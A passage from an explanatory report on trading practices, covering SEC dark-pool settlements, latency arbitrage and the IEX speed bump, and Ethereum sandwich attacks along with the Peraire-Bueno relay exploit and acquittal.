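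Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares and brought in $2.08 million, or about 0.16 cents a share. ITG had capped Omega's positions at $500,000, so the case is better evidence of how easily an operator could misuse client orders than of how much a full-sized desk could have earned. The $18 million penalty was more than eight times Omega's revenue. At least 140 ITG employees, not only Omega's staff, could see clients' confidential trading information. They included at least three hourly interns, although the rules limited access to staff who ran the pool or handled its compliance.

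### Operators that misrepresented who was in the pool

Barclays and Credit Suisse offered clients protection by classifying traders by their behavior. Barclays' Liquidity Profiling tool sorted traders into categories from 0, the most aggressive, to 5, the least, and clients could refuse to trade with any category. BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Barclays and Credit Suisse SEC Dark Pools Settlement* (2016), which reprints the summary of the SEC's order, quotes Barclays as claiming to run weekly surveillance reports, but Barclays generally didn't run them, nor did it continuously police the pool with the tools it advertised.

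Barclays also changed the tool's results by hand. Most of the changes moved traders into more aggressive categories, which gave clients more protection. But Barclays sometimes moved traders, including its own market-making desk, from aggressive categories such as 0 and 1 to the less aggressive 4 and 5. Clients who had blocked aggressive traders then traded with them anyway. According to the SEC, Barclays did this to make these traders' orders more likely to be filled in its pool.

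Barclays also misled clients with a sales chart that supposedly showed the pool's top 100 participants. It removed the largest aggressive trader from it in October 2012 and kept using the chart until May 2014. Barclays also overstated its use of fast data feeds from exchanges. Some employees with no role in running the pool could look up clients' orders if they knew the right computer language.

Credit Suisse's alpha scoring was meant to identify "opportunistic" traders, whose trades tended to harm institutional investors. In its order on the bank's Crossfinder pool, the SEC (2016) found that staff sometimes ignored the scores and left high-frequency traders out of the opportunistic category. Credit Suisse also scored each trader's order streams separately, so a firm with one opportunistic stream could use another to reach clients who had chosen to avoid opportunistic traders.

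Credit Suisse also sent order information outside its dark pool, Crossfinder. Until August 2013, its order router received a feed of the orders waiting in the pool, including those clients had sent there directly. The feed showed each order's stock, direction, price and size, but no client names. Until July 2011, another program used similar data to send messages to the routers of one stock exchange and, briefly, a second. To attract matching orders, the messages showed whether a client wanted to buy or sell, but not the true size of the order. Other traders in Crossfinder did not receive these messages.

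Credit Suisse offered some clients' orders directly to two high-frequency trading firms through a separate system called Crosslink. When a child order was available, Credit Suisse's router sent a firm the stock, price and number of shares, and the firm could trade with the order or ignore it. Crosslink completed about 19.1 million trades between 2009 and 2012, averaging around 430 shares each. The SEC's order does not describe the firms trading ahead of these client orders, but the firms had the information to try, and Credit Suisse hadn't told clients that the firms would receive it.

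In later settlements, ITG paid $12 million over its disclosure of POSIT clients' trading information (SEC, 2018), and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, fined Barclays $2 million for order-routing failures.

### Why operators had a reason to expose orders

A trader who hides an order from the market in a dark pool still shows it to the pool's operator, who may earn more by letting others see it or trade against it. Pools earn commissions when orders trade, and fast traders can supply much of the trading volume. In a 2009 interview, Pipeline's Berkeley described nearly all other venues as "addicted" to the volume that high-frequency traders bring. At the time, Pipeline's own high-frequency affiliate was on one side of most trades in its pool.

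The operators' interests sometimes matched their clients'. A fund that wants to buy 100,000 shares needs sellers, and a pool that excludes every professional trader may have few. Some of Credit Suisse's disclosures were meant to find matches that clients would have welcomed. But clients need to know about a leak to decide whether a better chance of trading justifies it.

At ITG and Credit Suisse, protection also depended on how an order arrived. Omega's strategy in POSIT targeted other brokers' orders but not those that funds sent directly. Credit Suisse likewise sent exchange routers messages about brokers' orders by default, but not about funds' orders, because it assumed that funds cared about secrecy while brokers cared about finding someone to trade with. But brokers also trade for pension funds and individuals, so a pension fund could lose the protection if its order came through another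 broker.

All four settlements focused on misleading statements and weak safeguards, not on trading ahead itself. In Pipeline's case, the SEC noted that it was not using "front running" to mean the illegal practice of misusing specific knowledge of a client's order.

### What clients can choose and check

A fund can choose its counterparties, set a minimum fill size and send orders only to pools that classify traders by behavior, but each choice reduces its chances to trade. In LX, "high alpha" traders accounted for 10.9 percent of trading in July 2026, so a fund that blocked them would have missed those trades. Minimum sizes exclude far more, since only about 11 percent of the pool's shares traded in lots of 2,000 or more, and 3.3 percent in lots of 10,000 or more. A high minimum may keep probers away, but it can also leave a fund waiting for hours.

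Classifying traders by behavior avoids treating every high-frequency trader as harmful, which the Australian evidence on large orders shows is wrong. The classifications need frequent updates because traders change their behavior. Barclays' July 2026 summary lists 24 traders whose category changed, and no manual overrides. Clients still depend on the operator to apply the method honestly, and even a randomized trial of pools can't show whether anyone looked at their orders.

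The SEC responded by requiring operators to describe their pools publicly. The older Form ATS, which Pipeline and ITG had failed to update properly, was confidential, so ITG's clients would not have seen Omega there even if ITG had reported it. In 2018 the SEC adopted a public version, Form ATS-N, on which operators describe trading by their own desks and affiliates and how they separate different kinds of traders. In its *FAQs* (2026), Barclays refers clients to the form on the SEC's website to find out which employees can see confidential trading information.

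The form would have helped Pipeline's clients most, since an accurate answer would have revealed the affiliate. It is less clear that it would have helped clients of Barclays and Credit Suisse, which had already given detailed but false descriptions of their protections. Asking for more detail doesn't by itself make the answers true. The form also concerns the pool, and Crosslink was outside Crossfinder, so a fund still has to ask what the broker's router does with an order before it reaches the pool.

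Bill Singer, who publishes BrokeAndBroker, doubted that penalties would deter false answers. He dismissed the 2016 settlements as "check-book regulatory diplomacy" and wondered how quickly the SEC would exempt the banks from further consequences. A database at NYU records that the SEC had already done so for Barclays on the day of the settlement, by waiving a rule that would have barred the bank from using a common exemption for private securities offerings. Barclays did have to accept an independent monitor of its electronic trading division, according to a New York Attorney General's statement republished by Mondo Visione.

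### Effects on costs and public prices

Even in an honest pool, waiting for a midpoint trade doesn't always save money. In the example with quotes of $20.00 and $20.02, a fund that finds a seller saves one cent a share. If it finds no seller and the price rises by ten cents, it pays ten cents a share more. With only these two outcomes, the fund has to find a seller more than ten times out of eleven to save money on average. The price often does rise when a buy order goes unfilled, because buy orders are hardest to fill when many others are buying too.

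Zhu (2014), in *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?*, argued that investors who have the same good news all want to buy, so they have trouble finding sellers in a dark pool and often go to an exchange instead. Uninformed investors are more evenly split between buying and selling, so they match more easily. Under certain conditions, a dark pool therefore makes public prices more accurate by removing uninformed orders from the exchange. It also widens spreads on the exchange, just as traders who announce their orders can widen spreads for those who don't.

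*Dark Trading and Price Discovery* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2015) used Australian data to test how dark trading affects prices. Small amounts of dark trading did no harm and may have made prices more accurate. Once dark trades other than large blocks exceeded roughly 10 percent of trading in a stock, prices became less accurate. The study found no evidence of harm from large block trades.

That result supports the original purpose of dark pools more than their current use. Pipeline advertised itself as a place to trade blocks of at least 10,000 shares, but in July 2026 nearly 97 percent of the shares in LX traded in smaller lots.

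## Predictable order routing, latency arbitrage and the IEX speed bump

A fund that buys on public exchanges rather than in dark pools seldom finds all the shares it wants on one exchange. Its broker therefore uses a smart order router, a program that compares the quotes on every exchange, decides how many shares to buy on each and sends the orders. Seventeen exchanges now trade US stocks, about twice as many as in 2005, according to Mondaq's *From Rigid Routing To Best Execution* (2026).

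US rules make order routing partly predictable. Rule 611, the order protection rule, generally bars an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. If several exchanges offer shares at $20.01, a large buyer normally has to send orders to all of them before paying $20.02 anywhere. Anyone who can see the quotes can work out where those orders will go. The exchanges' computers are in different places, so orders sent together arrive at different times.

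### One order in microseconds

In this hypothetical example, a router sends an order to each of three exchanges at the same instant, each to buy 1,000 shares at $20.01. Exchange A is 5 kilometers away, B is 25 and C is 55, all along one line. Signals in optical fiber take about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) per kilometer. A fast trading firm has a computer next to A's and microwave links to B and C. Microwave signals take only about 3.3 microseconds per kilometer.

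| Microseconds after the router sends the orders | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | The fund's order reaches A and buys 1,000 shares |
| 50 | The fast firm has seen the trade and sends messages to B and C |
| 117 | The firm's message reaches B |
| 125 | The fund's order reaches B |
| 217 | The firm's message reaches C |
| 275 | The fund's order reaches C |

The fast firm made the offer at B and cancels it 8 microseconds before the fund's order arrives. Somebody else made the offer at C, and the firm buys those shares 58 microseconds before the fund's order gets there. The firm then offers 1,000 shares on each exchange at $20.02, and the fund pays $20 more than it expected.

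Canceling costs the firm little, but buying at C is risky. If the purchase at A was the whole order, the firm may have to sell its 1,000 shares at the best bid of $20.00 and lose $10, as much as it gains when it is right. Before fees, it has to be right more than half the time to profit.

### Thor

Brad Katsuyama, a trader at the Royal Bank of Canada in New York, noticed that offers on his screen disappeared when he tried to accept them. In *Flash Boys* (2014), the journalist Michael Lewis reports that Katsuyama's team found that orders traded in full when sent to one exchange but not when sent to several. The team built a router called Thor, which delayed the orders to the nearer exchanges so that all the orders arrived together.

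In the example above, Thor would send the order for C immediately, the order for B 150 microseconds later and the order for A 250 microseconds after the first. All three would arrive 275 microseconds after the first was sent, before the fast firm could react to any of them. The orders don't have to arrive at exactly the same time, because the firm needs 25 microseconds to respond to the trade at A and another 67 to reach B. The fund's order is safe if it reaches B within 92 microseconds of the trade at A. Variation in travel times was a harder problem, and Lewis reports that Thor worked unreliably until the team controlled the routes its messages took.

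Thor protects only the orders in a single sweep of the exchanges. Once those orders have traded, everyone can see that somebody bought 3,000 shares, and a fund that wants a million still has to hide the rest of its parent order.

### What the evidence supports in "Flash Boys"

Katsuyama was right that quotes vanish. Van Kervel (2015), in *Competition for Order Flow with Fast and Slow Traders*, found that trades in large UK shares led to cancellations on competing venues equal to more than half of the trade's size. But much of this is ordinary market making. A market maker who wants to sell 1,000 shares may offer all 1,000 on each of three exchanges and cancel the other two offers when one trades. The displayed total overstates what a buyer can get, though nobody has bought ahead of him.

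Lewis also popularized the claim that fast traders see an order on one exchange and race it to the next. Aquilina and Ysusi found no systematic sign of this in the UK, but gave two reasons why the US might differ. Britain has no order protection rule, so brokers can choose routes that are hard to predict, and the UK venues are all within a few miles of each other, so faster traders gain less time. Their results therefore don't rule out the practice in the US. They also found that some slow firms regularly sent orders a few milliseconds apart in a somewhat predictable pattern, although other traders couldn't see which firm an order came from.

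The book's larger claim, that the US market is rigged against ordinary investors, goes well beyond this evidence. A small investor's order usually trades in full at one venue, so no part of it is left for faster traders to get ahead of at another venue.

There is better evidence for latency arbitrage, which means profiting from a price change before slower traders can update their orders. The fast trader only has to notice that a price has moved in one place and trade at the old price somewhere else, without predicting anyone's next order.

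### Speed races in London

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using about nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. Ordinary market data show only who won, but the exchange's messages also include orders that arrived too late to trade and cancellations that arrived after the quote was taken. The researchers counted a race when several firms went for the same quote almost simultaneously and at least one failed.

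The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 latency-arbitrage races a day, or about one a minute. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, yet they made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses. The average race was worth about half the smallest possible price step, or roughly £2.

The study put the total cost at about 0.5 basis points of all trading, or $50 on $1 million. The extra cost that Sağlam linked to more predictable orders was over three times as large. The markets and years differ, but a fund with a large order probably has more to gain from hiding its schedule than from an end to speed races.

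Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated that ending the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity by 17 percent, and that the sums at stake were about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the count of London races because it extends results from one exchange to markets with different rules and distances. A US appeals court has nevertheless put investors' annual losses at roughly $5 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026).

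### A delay of 350 microseconds

Katsuyama and several colleagues left the Royal Bank of Canada and in 2013 opened IEX, a trading venue that delays incoming and outgoing messages by 350 microseconds. The delay comes largely from about 38 miles of coiled optical fiber between the point where members connect and the computer that matches orders. Lewis reports that the fastest signal to the most distant exchange took 320 microseconds, and the founders rounded this up to 350.

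The delay protects pegged orders, whose price follows the public quotes. Suppose the best bid and ask are $20.00 and $20.02, and a fund has an order at IEX to buy at the midpoint, $20.01. The public quotes then fall to $19.98 and $20.00. A fast trader gets a sell order to IEX in 200 microseconds, while IEX needs 300 to receive the new quotes and reprice the fund's order. Without the delay, the trader sells to the fund at $20.01 and buys the shares back elsewhere at $20.00. With the delay, his order arrives after 550 microseconds, when the fund is bidding $19.99.

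IEX delays every member's orders, including those for pension funds. The delay provides protection because it doesn't apply to the data IEX receives from other exchanges or to repricing inside its own system. A fund whose order runs for hours loses nothing significant by waiting.

The speed bump does not protect a market maker who displays an ordinary limit order. Her cancellation spends the same 350 microseconds in the coil as the order from the trader trying to beat her, so she still has to be faster than that trader, as on any other exchange.

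Peng, Guo and Meng compared IEX with nine other major US exchanges in early 2017. For small and medium-sized stocks, IEX was among the venues with the lowest adverse selection, the loss from trading just before the price moves against the trader. This could partly reflect who chooses to trade there. In a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, Zhu (2022) found that a very similar delay on the NYSE American exchange had a very different effect because of a few design choices. This is consistent with the idea that what an exchange does during the delay matters as much as its length.

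### Predicting the next price

The delay also fails when fast traders predict a price change instead of reacting to one. IEX says these predictions can come milliseconds before the last quote at a price is gone, and a delay long enough to stop them would be impractical. So IEX built the crumbling quote indicator, which predicts price changes too. Because of the delay, the indicator only has to make its prediction within 350 microseconds of the fast trader's.

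Suppose eight exchanges are bidding $20.00 for a stock. If six of them drop that price within a millisecond, the other two will probably follow. A simple formula for the probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −1 − 0.7 × (exchanges still bidding $20.00) + 0.6 × (exchanges that have just stopped)

These coefficients are invented. The formula gives 0.1 percent when all eight exchanges are still bidding, 48 percent when three are left, and 77 percent when two are left. With a threshold of 50 percent, the signal comes on when the sixth exchange drops out.

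IEX calls its model "proprietary", but it has published the formula in its rulebook. Earlier published versions had the same general form but more inputs. According to IEX, the signal is on only 0.02 percent of the time, or about five seconds per trading day.

Some hidden pegged orders stop offering a better price when the signal is on. A discretionary peg order to buy, for example, can normally trade at prices up to the midpoint, but not while the signal predicts a fall. IEX later extended this idea to displayed orders with the D-Limit (discretionary limit) order. When the signal comes on, a D-Limit bid at $20.00 moves down to $19.99. IEX reprices the order itself, so no message from the member has to pass through the coil.

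Publishing the signal's formula lets anyone study it for weaknesses. A trader could trigger the signal by withdrawing his own bids from several exchanges, but he would gain little because a D-Limit bid drops to a lower price when the signal comes on. The two Norwegians, by contrast, pushed the Timber Hill robot's price up and then sold shares back to it at that higher price.

Keeping the signal off looks more promising. The invented formula counts exchanges and ignores the number of shares, much as Timber Hill's robot ignored volume. A trader who expects a fall could leave bids for 100 shares on each of four exchanges. The formula would still count those exchanges while he sold 2,000 shares to D-Limit bids at $20.00. If the price then drops a cent, he gains $20 on his sales and loses $4 on the small bids. But other fast sellers would probably take those bids within microseconds, so he would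 have very little time.

### The fight over approval

IEX began as an off-exchange venue, then applied to become a stock exchange, which would make other exchanges honor its best displayed quotes under the order protection rule. Fortune (2016) reported that Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS opposed the application. Critics argued that an intentional delay broke the SEC's rules, which protected only quotes that other traders could reach immediately. The SEC approved IEX on June 17, 2016, and interpreted "immediately" to allow a delay too short to matter in practice, which its staff took to mean less than a millisecond.

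IEX had planned to let its own router send orders to other exchanges without the outgoing delay, which would have given it an advantage over every competing broker's router. In response to an objection, IEX redesigned its router to face the same delay.

The SEC approved the D-Limit on August 26, 2020. Citadel Securities, a large market maker and high-frequency trader, asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the decision. It argued that the SEC lacked evidence for one of its findings and had acted arbitrarily in three others. The court rejected the challenge in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022). According to The TRADE's *Citadel Securities loses ‘Flash Boys’ appeal* (2022), the judges noted that nobody had claimed latency arbitrage was unlawful, and described the issue as "whether the SEC may allow IEX to innovate".

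Nasdaq criticized the D-Limit because orders of this type traded only 25 percent of their shares, which it contrasted with nearly 100 percent on markets without a speed bump. IEX replied that the figures are not comparable, because the 25 percent measures the success of traders who place orders and wait, while the nearly 100 percent measures the success of traders who try to take a displayed quote. IEX is right about that, but its reply does not show how often someone who tries to take a D-Limit quote finds it gone.

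That question matters because a router's own orders can trigger the signal. If a fund's router buys the offers on six exchanges and its order reaches IEX last, the D-Limit offers there may already have moved up a cent. This is the same problem that led Katsuyama's team to build Thor, and the fund can solve it the same way, by timing its orders to arrive together and allowing for the extra 350 microseconds. The SEC found no evidence that D-Limit orders would force brokers to make material changes to their routing, which is plausible as long as IEX is small.

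Global Trading's *The IEX D-Limit Proposal* raised the possibility that other exchanges would copy a successful D-Limit. A large part of the market's displayed quotes could then disappear at the same time, perhaps when traders most needed them. IEX argues instead that speed races already drive investors into dark trading, and that protection would lead them to display their orders again. Both effects could occur, with more orders displayed in quiet markets and fewer when prices begin to move.

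### Replacing continuous trading with auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed speed races on continuous trading, in which an exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival. They studied two products that track the S&P 500, a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When one's price moved before the other's, a trader could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. As technology got faster, the typical duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. Traders had to be faster to capture them, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed.

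Investors pay for this through wider spreads. Suppose a market maker trades 50 times with ordinary investors for every ten public price jumps of three cents, and somebody takes her old quote at every jump. If h is half her spread in cents, she breaks even when

50h = 10 × (3 − h)

which gives h = 0.5. She has to charge a one-cent spread even though nobody she trades with has any private information.

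Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them at a single price in frequent auctions, perhaps one every 100 milliseconds. A market maker then usually has time to withdraw an outdated quote before the next auction. If the quote remains, the traders who want it have to compete on price, which moves the price to its new level. A trader who is 100 microseconds faster benefits only when news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, or about 0.1 percent of the time at that interval.

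Critics reply that traders would still race to submit orders at the last moment, when they know the most about prices elsewhere. The calculation above suggests this advantage would be small, but it assumes that news arrives at random times. A stronger objection is that if one exchange holds auctions while sixteen trade continuously, prices keep moving between its auctions, and a fund that wants to trade in several places can't be sure which orders will be filled. Traders who hedge one product with another face the same uncertainty.

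Exchanges have little reason to be the first to adopt batch auctions, since they sell fast connections and data to the firms competing on speed. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which had matched orders in auctions every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Its interval was fifty times as long as the one Budish and his coauthors had in mind, so the switch is little evidence about auctions at their interval, but it shows that an exchange with working auctions may still give them up.

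### IEX and the order protection rule in 2026

IEX remains a small exchange. In the third quarter of 2026, it handled just over 4 percent of US stock trading and about 8.5 percent of stock trading on exchanges, according to OCC (2026), the clearinghouse for US options. IEX opened a second market, IEX Options, on October 2.

Stale quotes are a greater danger in options because a single company can have hundreds of listed options, and a move in its share price can make many of their quotes wrong at once. IEX offers market makers a tool that compares the best option quotes on other exchanges with the price of the underlying share. If the two are no longer consistent, IEX cancels the market maker's quote or moves it to a safer price, depending on the market maker's instructions. The tool uses a fixed formula, which IEX discloses in its rules.

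Citadel Securities sued again after the SEC approved the options market in September 2025. Its lawyer told the judges that the plan favored "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). This argument is stronger against the options tool, which protects only market makers, than it would be against the D-Limit, which every IEX member can use. IEX answers that protected market makers will quote better prices to everyone else, but the new market has not been open long enough to test that. Citadel also disputed that latency arbitrage exists in options and that IEX could target it accurately. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) rejected all of Citadel's arguments on May 29.

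On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, which made order routing predictable. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had voted against the rule as a commissioner in 2005 (Mondaq, *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule*, 2026). Citadel Securities wants to keep the rule and has warned that repeal could draw small investors' orders away from exchanges and weaken the public quotes (Chmiel, *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*, 2026). In October, an SEC official said that the rule would probably end in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, 2026). The proposal leaves in place a separate rule for options (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

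Without Rule 611, American brokers could vary their routes as British ones do, though they would still have to seek the best execution reasonably available for clients and would often use the same exchanges. IEX would lose the guarantee that other exchanges honor its displayed stock quotes. An exchange that wanted a longer delay, or an auction every tenth of a second, would no longer have to make its quotes immediately accessible to qualify for that guarantee, but it would have to persuade brokers to send it orders.

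## Ethereum trading bots that simulate others and were baited in turn

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly, and people use it to trade digital currencies without a broker. A trading bot on Ethereum may have several seconds to read an order before the order executes, whereas a fast trader who sees a fund buy on one stock exchange has microseconds to reach the next exchange before the fund does. The bot can also run the order on its own computer to see how it will change the price.

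### Orders that everyone can read

To trade, a user signs a transaction and broadcasts it to the network. The transaction then waits in the mempool, the public queue of transactions awaiting confirmation. Every 12 seconds, one validator gets the right to add a block of transactions to the ledger. Validators put up a deposit in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and can lose some of it for breaking the network's rules. Whoever fills a block chooses which waiting transactions go into it and in what order.

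The programs that carry out the trades are public too. Most tokens and exchanges on Ethereum are smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that run when a transaction calls them. Anyone can simulate a pending transaction by copying the contracts' code and current balances, running the transaction on the copy and looking at the result. An Ethereum bot can read an order's direction, size and worst acceptable price directly, whereas an observer of US stock trades has to infer a hidden order from regular trade times and sizes.

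*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documented the early bots. In November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market price, probably because of a typo. A bot bought the token from another trader and sold it to this buyer in a single transaction. By the time of the study, bots had earned at least $6 million from trades that locked in a profit this way.

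Bots that found the same opportunity competed by offering higher fees to go first. In one contest, two bots sent the first four bids within 1.7 seconds and raised the price per unit of computation from 25.10 to 28.81. The fees went to miners, who at the time chose the transactions in each block. Daian and colleagues introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit that miners could take from smart contracts, for example by choosing the order of transactions. Validators replaced miners in 2022, and the term is now "maximal extractable value", or MEV.

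### A sandwich in a pool of ether and tokens

Many Ethereum exchanges use a smart contract instead of an order book. The contract holds a pool of two assets and trades with anyone, at a price that depends on how much of each it holds. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 1,000,000 tokens, charges no fees and keeps the product of the two amounts constant at one billion. A buyer who pays in 10 ETH raises the pool's ETH to 1,010, so its tokens must fall to 1,000,000,000 / 1,010, or about 990,099. She gets the difference of 9,901 tokens.

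In a sandwich attack, a bot buys just before a pending purchase and sells just after it. If the bot also spends 10 ETH, the pool changes like this:

| Step | ETH in pool | Tokens in pool | Trader receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| Bot buys with 10 ETH | 1,010 | 990,099 | 9,901 tokens |
| Victim buys with 10 ETH | 1,020 | 980,392 | 9,707 tokens |
| Bot sells its 9,901 tokens | 1,009.802 | 990,293 | 10.198 ETH |

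The bot makes 0.198 ETH, and the victim gets about 2 percent fewer tokens than she would have without it.

She can limit the damage by stating the fewest tokens she will accept, usually as a percentage below the current quote. If the trade would bring her fewer, the contract cancels it. When the pool starts with X ETH, the victim spends v and the bot spends a first, she receives this fraction of what she would otherwise have got:

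X(X + v) / ((X + a)(X + a + v))

The bot wants to spend as much as it can without pushing her below her limit. For the 10 ETH purchase, the formula gives these results:

| Victim's tolerance | Fewest tokens she accepts | Most the bot can spend first | Bot's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 9,851 | 2.5 ETH | 0.05 ETH |
| 1% | 9,802 | 5.1 ETH | 0.10 ETH |
| 2% | 9,703 | 10.2 ETH | 0.20 ETH |
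| 5% | 9,406 | 26.1 ETH | 0.50 ETH |

The profit is roughly the trader's tolerance multiplied by the size of her order. Setting the tolerance to zero would prevent this, but her order could then fail because of ordinary trading. If another buyer spent 1 ETH before her, she would get 0.2 percent fewer tokens, so her order would fail and she would still pay the network's fee.

Exchange fees partly protect small orders. If the pool kept 0.3 percent of every trade, the bot would pay the fee twice, and a victim who spent less than about 3 ETH would not move the price enough to cover both fees. The bot also has to pay for its place in the block.

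### Poisoned tokens and the checks against them

Bots can make some trades almost riskless. Daian and colleagues explain that a smart contract can carry out several trades in one transaction and undo them all if any fails. A bot that tries to buy a token for 2 ETH on one exchange and sell it for 3 ETH on another therefore completes both trades or neither.

A sandwich bot can't protect itself this way, because the victim's trade comes between the bot's purchase and its sale. If only the purchase goes through, the bot is left with tokens it didn't want. Sandwich bots therefore send the purchase, the victim's trade and the sale as a bundle to a builder, a specialist that assembles blocks. The builder agrees to include all three in that order or none.

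Other traders trap the bots with poisoned tokens. A token's creator writes the rule for transferring it, and the rule can treat the creator differently from everyone else. In a simple version, the creator sets up a pool, broadcasts a large purchase as bait and waits for a bot to buy first. The bot's 10 ETH should buy 9,901 tokens, but the transfer rule delivers only a tenth of them. The creator, who supplied the pool, then withdraws the bot's ether.

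A bot that calculates its profit from the pool's formula alone will fall for this, because the shortfall appears only when the token's actual code runs. Careful bots therefore simulate both the purchase and the sale with that code and trade only if they end up with more ether. The creator can respond with a token whose rule depends on something that differs between a simulation and a real block, such as the block number, so that it trades normally only in the simulation. A bot can have its own contract cancel the purchase when too few tokens arrive, but this doesn't help if the token blocks only the later sale. Trading only established tokens is safer, but the bot then misses many opportunities.

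Even a perfect simulation of the tokens assumes that the bot's transactions will run in the order it arranged.

### The block that the Peraire-Bueno brothers replaced

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at MIT, changed the order of transactions in a block after the bots had committed their money. They exploited a flaw in the relay software for MEV-Boost, an open-source system that the developer group Flashbots introduced in 2022 and most validators use. Builders assemble blocks and offer them to validators through an intermediary called a relay. The validator first sees only the block's header, a short summary of the contents, and has to sign it before the relay releases the rest, so that the validator can't steal or rearrange the trades inside.

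According to the German news site BTC-ECHO, the brothers broadcast eight lure transactions just before their own validator's turn to propose a block. Sandwich bots bundled their trades around the lures, and the Ultrasound relay offered the validator a block containing these bundles. The validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents.

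The rest of the network rejected the block because its signature was invalid, so the brothers could propose another. Their second block kept the bots' purchases, which drove up the price of the tokens, but replaced the lure purchases with the brothers' own large sales of the same tokens at the higher price.

Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, reports an example from the trial in which a bot paid $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens. A hypothetical pool of 1 ETH and 1,000 tokens shows why a program might accept such a price. In this example, the lure is an offer to spend 10 ETH at almost any price.

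| Transaction | What the bot simulated | What the second block contained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bot spends 99 ETH | Bot gets 990 tokens | Bot gets 990 tokens |
| Brothers' transaction | Buys 0.9 tokens for 10 ETH | Sells 990 tokens for 99 ETH |
| Bot sells 990 tokens | Bot gets 109 ETH | Bot gets 0.5 ETH, if it can sell at all |

In a pool without fees, a bot loses nothing by overpaying if it can immediately sell back what it bought. The simulation correctly showed a 10 ETH profit for the block the bot had arranged.

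Prosecutors said the brothers gained about $25 million in about 12 seconds. Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) estimated the loss at about $20 million and found the same flaw in most relays' software. The network excluded the brothers' validator for signing two blocks in one turn and fined it about 1 ETH, then worth less than $2,000.

Developers released five patches in the following days, according to Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023). The extra checks slowed the relays, and on April 6 the network dropped an unusual number of proposed blocks. Later that month, the attacker contacted developers about a second weakness. Miller (2023) writes in *Disclosure* that the attacker asked them in return to use the name "low-carb-crusader" instead of "sandwich the ripper". Flashbots' records showed that nobody had used the second strategy.

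### A mistrial, then an acquittal

US prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024, with wire fraud as the central charge. At the trial in Manhattan in October 2025, the prosecution accused them of a "high-speed bait-and-switch", according to Raymond's *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*. The defense said they had played by Ethereum's rules and compared the scheme to "stealing a base in baseball", according to Blockworks. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, argued in a brief that only the software's explicit rules bound validators.

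The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on November 7, 2025. "Finding the appropriate standard was a struggle for us," one juror said, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*. Prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February, but on November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers and ordered the case closed.

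Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, a false statement that could affect what its recipient does, and Clarke found none. The lures contained no promise, because nobody who puts a trade in the public mempool agrees to let a bot sandwich it. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) adds that the lure transactions went through on the blockchain less than a minute later. The relay never checked the zeros in the header, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient".

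Prosecutors had also argued that by signing the header, the validator promised to publish a valid block. Clarke held that they hadn't proved this. On the evidence, the signature could equally have meant that the validator would either propose the block or pay a penalty.

She relied on the case of Avraham Eisenberg, which the brothers' lawyers had cited. In 2022 Eisenberg drove up the price of MNGO, a token of the lending and trading platform Mango Markets, and used the inflated value to borrow more than $100 million in cryptocurrency from the platform. A jury convicted him, but in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian set aside the wire fraud verdict because Eisenberg had made no materially false statement.

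The Eisenberg precedent protects manipulators less than it may seem. Eisenberg had also been convicted of commodities fraud and manipulation, and the court overturned those convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors tried to connect the offenses to the New York district through a vendor's staff in Manhattan and an investor in Poughkeepsie. The goodcrypto legal commentary *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory* concludes that courts may treat a trading strategy as manipulative even when nobody made an explicit false statement.

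Clarke treated spoofing as different because it takes place on regulated markets whose rules forbid it. She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Like the Norwegian judges who acquitted the Timber Hill traders, she did not endorse the conduct. Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes her as saying that she had not decided whether it was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes".

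Her point about the zeros is correct for the relay, which would have released the contents for an honest signature too. But the scheme needed the zeros, because they made the network reject the first block so that the second could take its place. Her reading of the signature is therefore the more important part of the decision. The 1 ETH penalty was far too small to deter anyone who stood to make $25 million, but that doesn't make the signature a promise. A relay or an exchange with binding terms of use might have given prosecutors the promise they needed.

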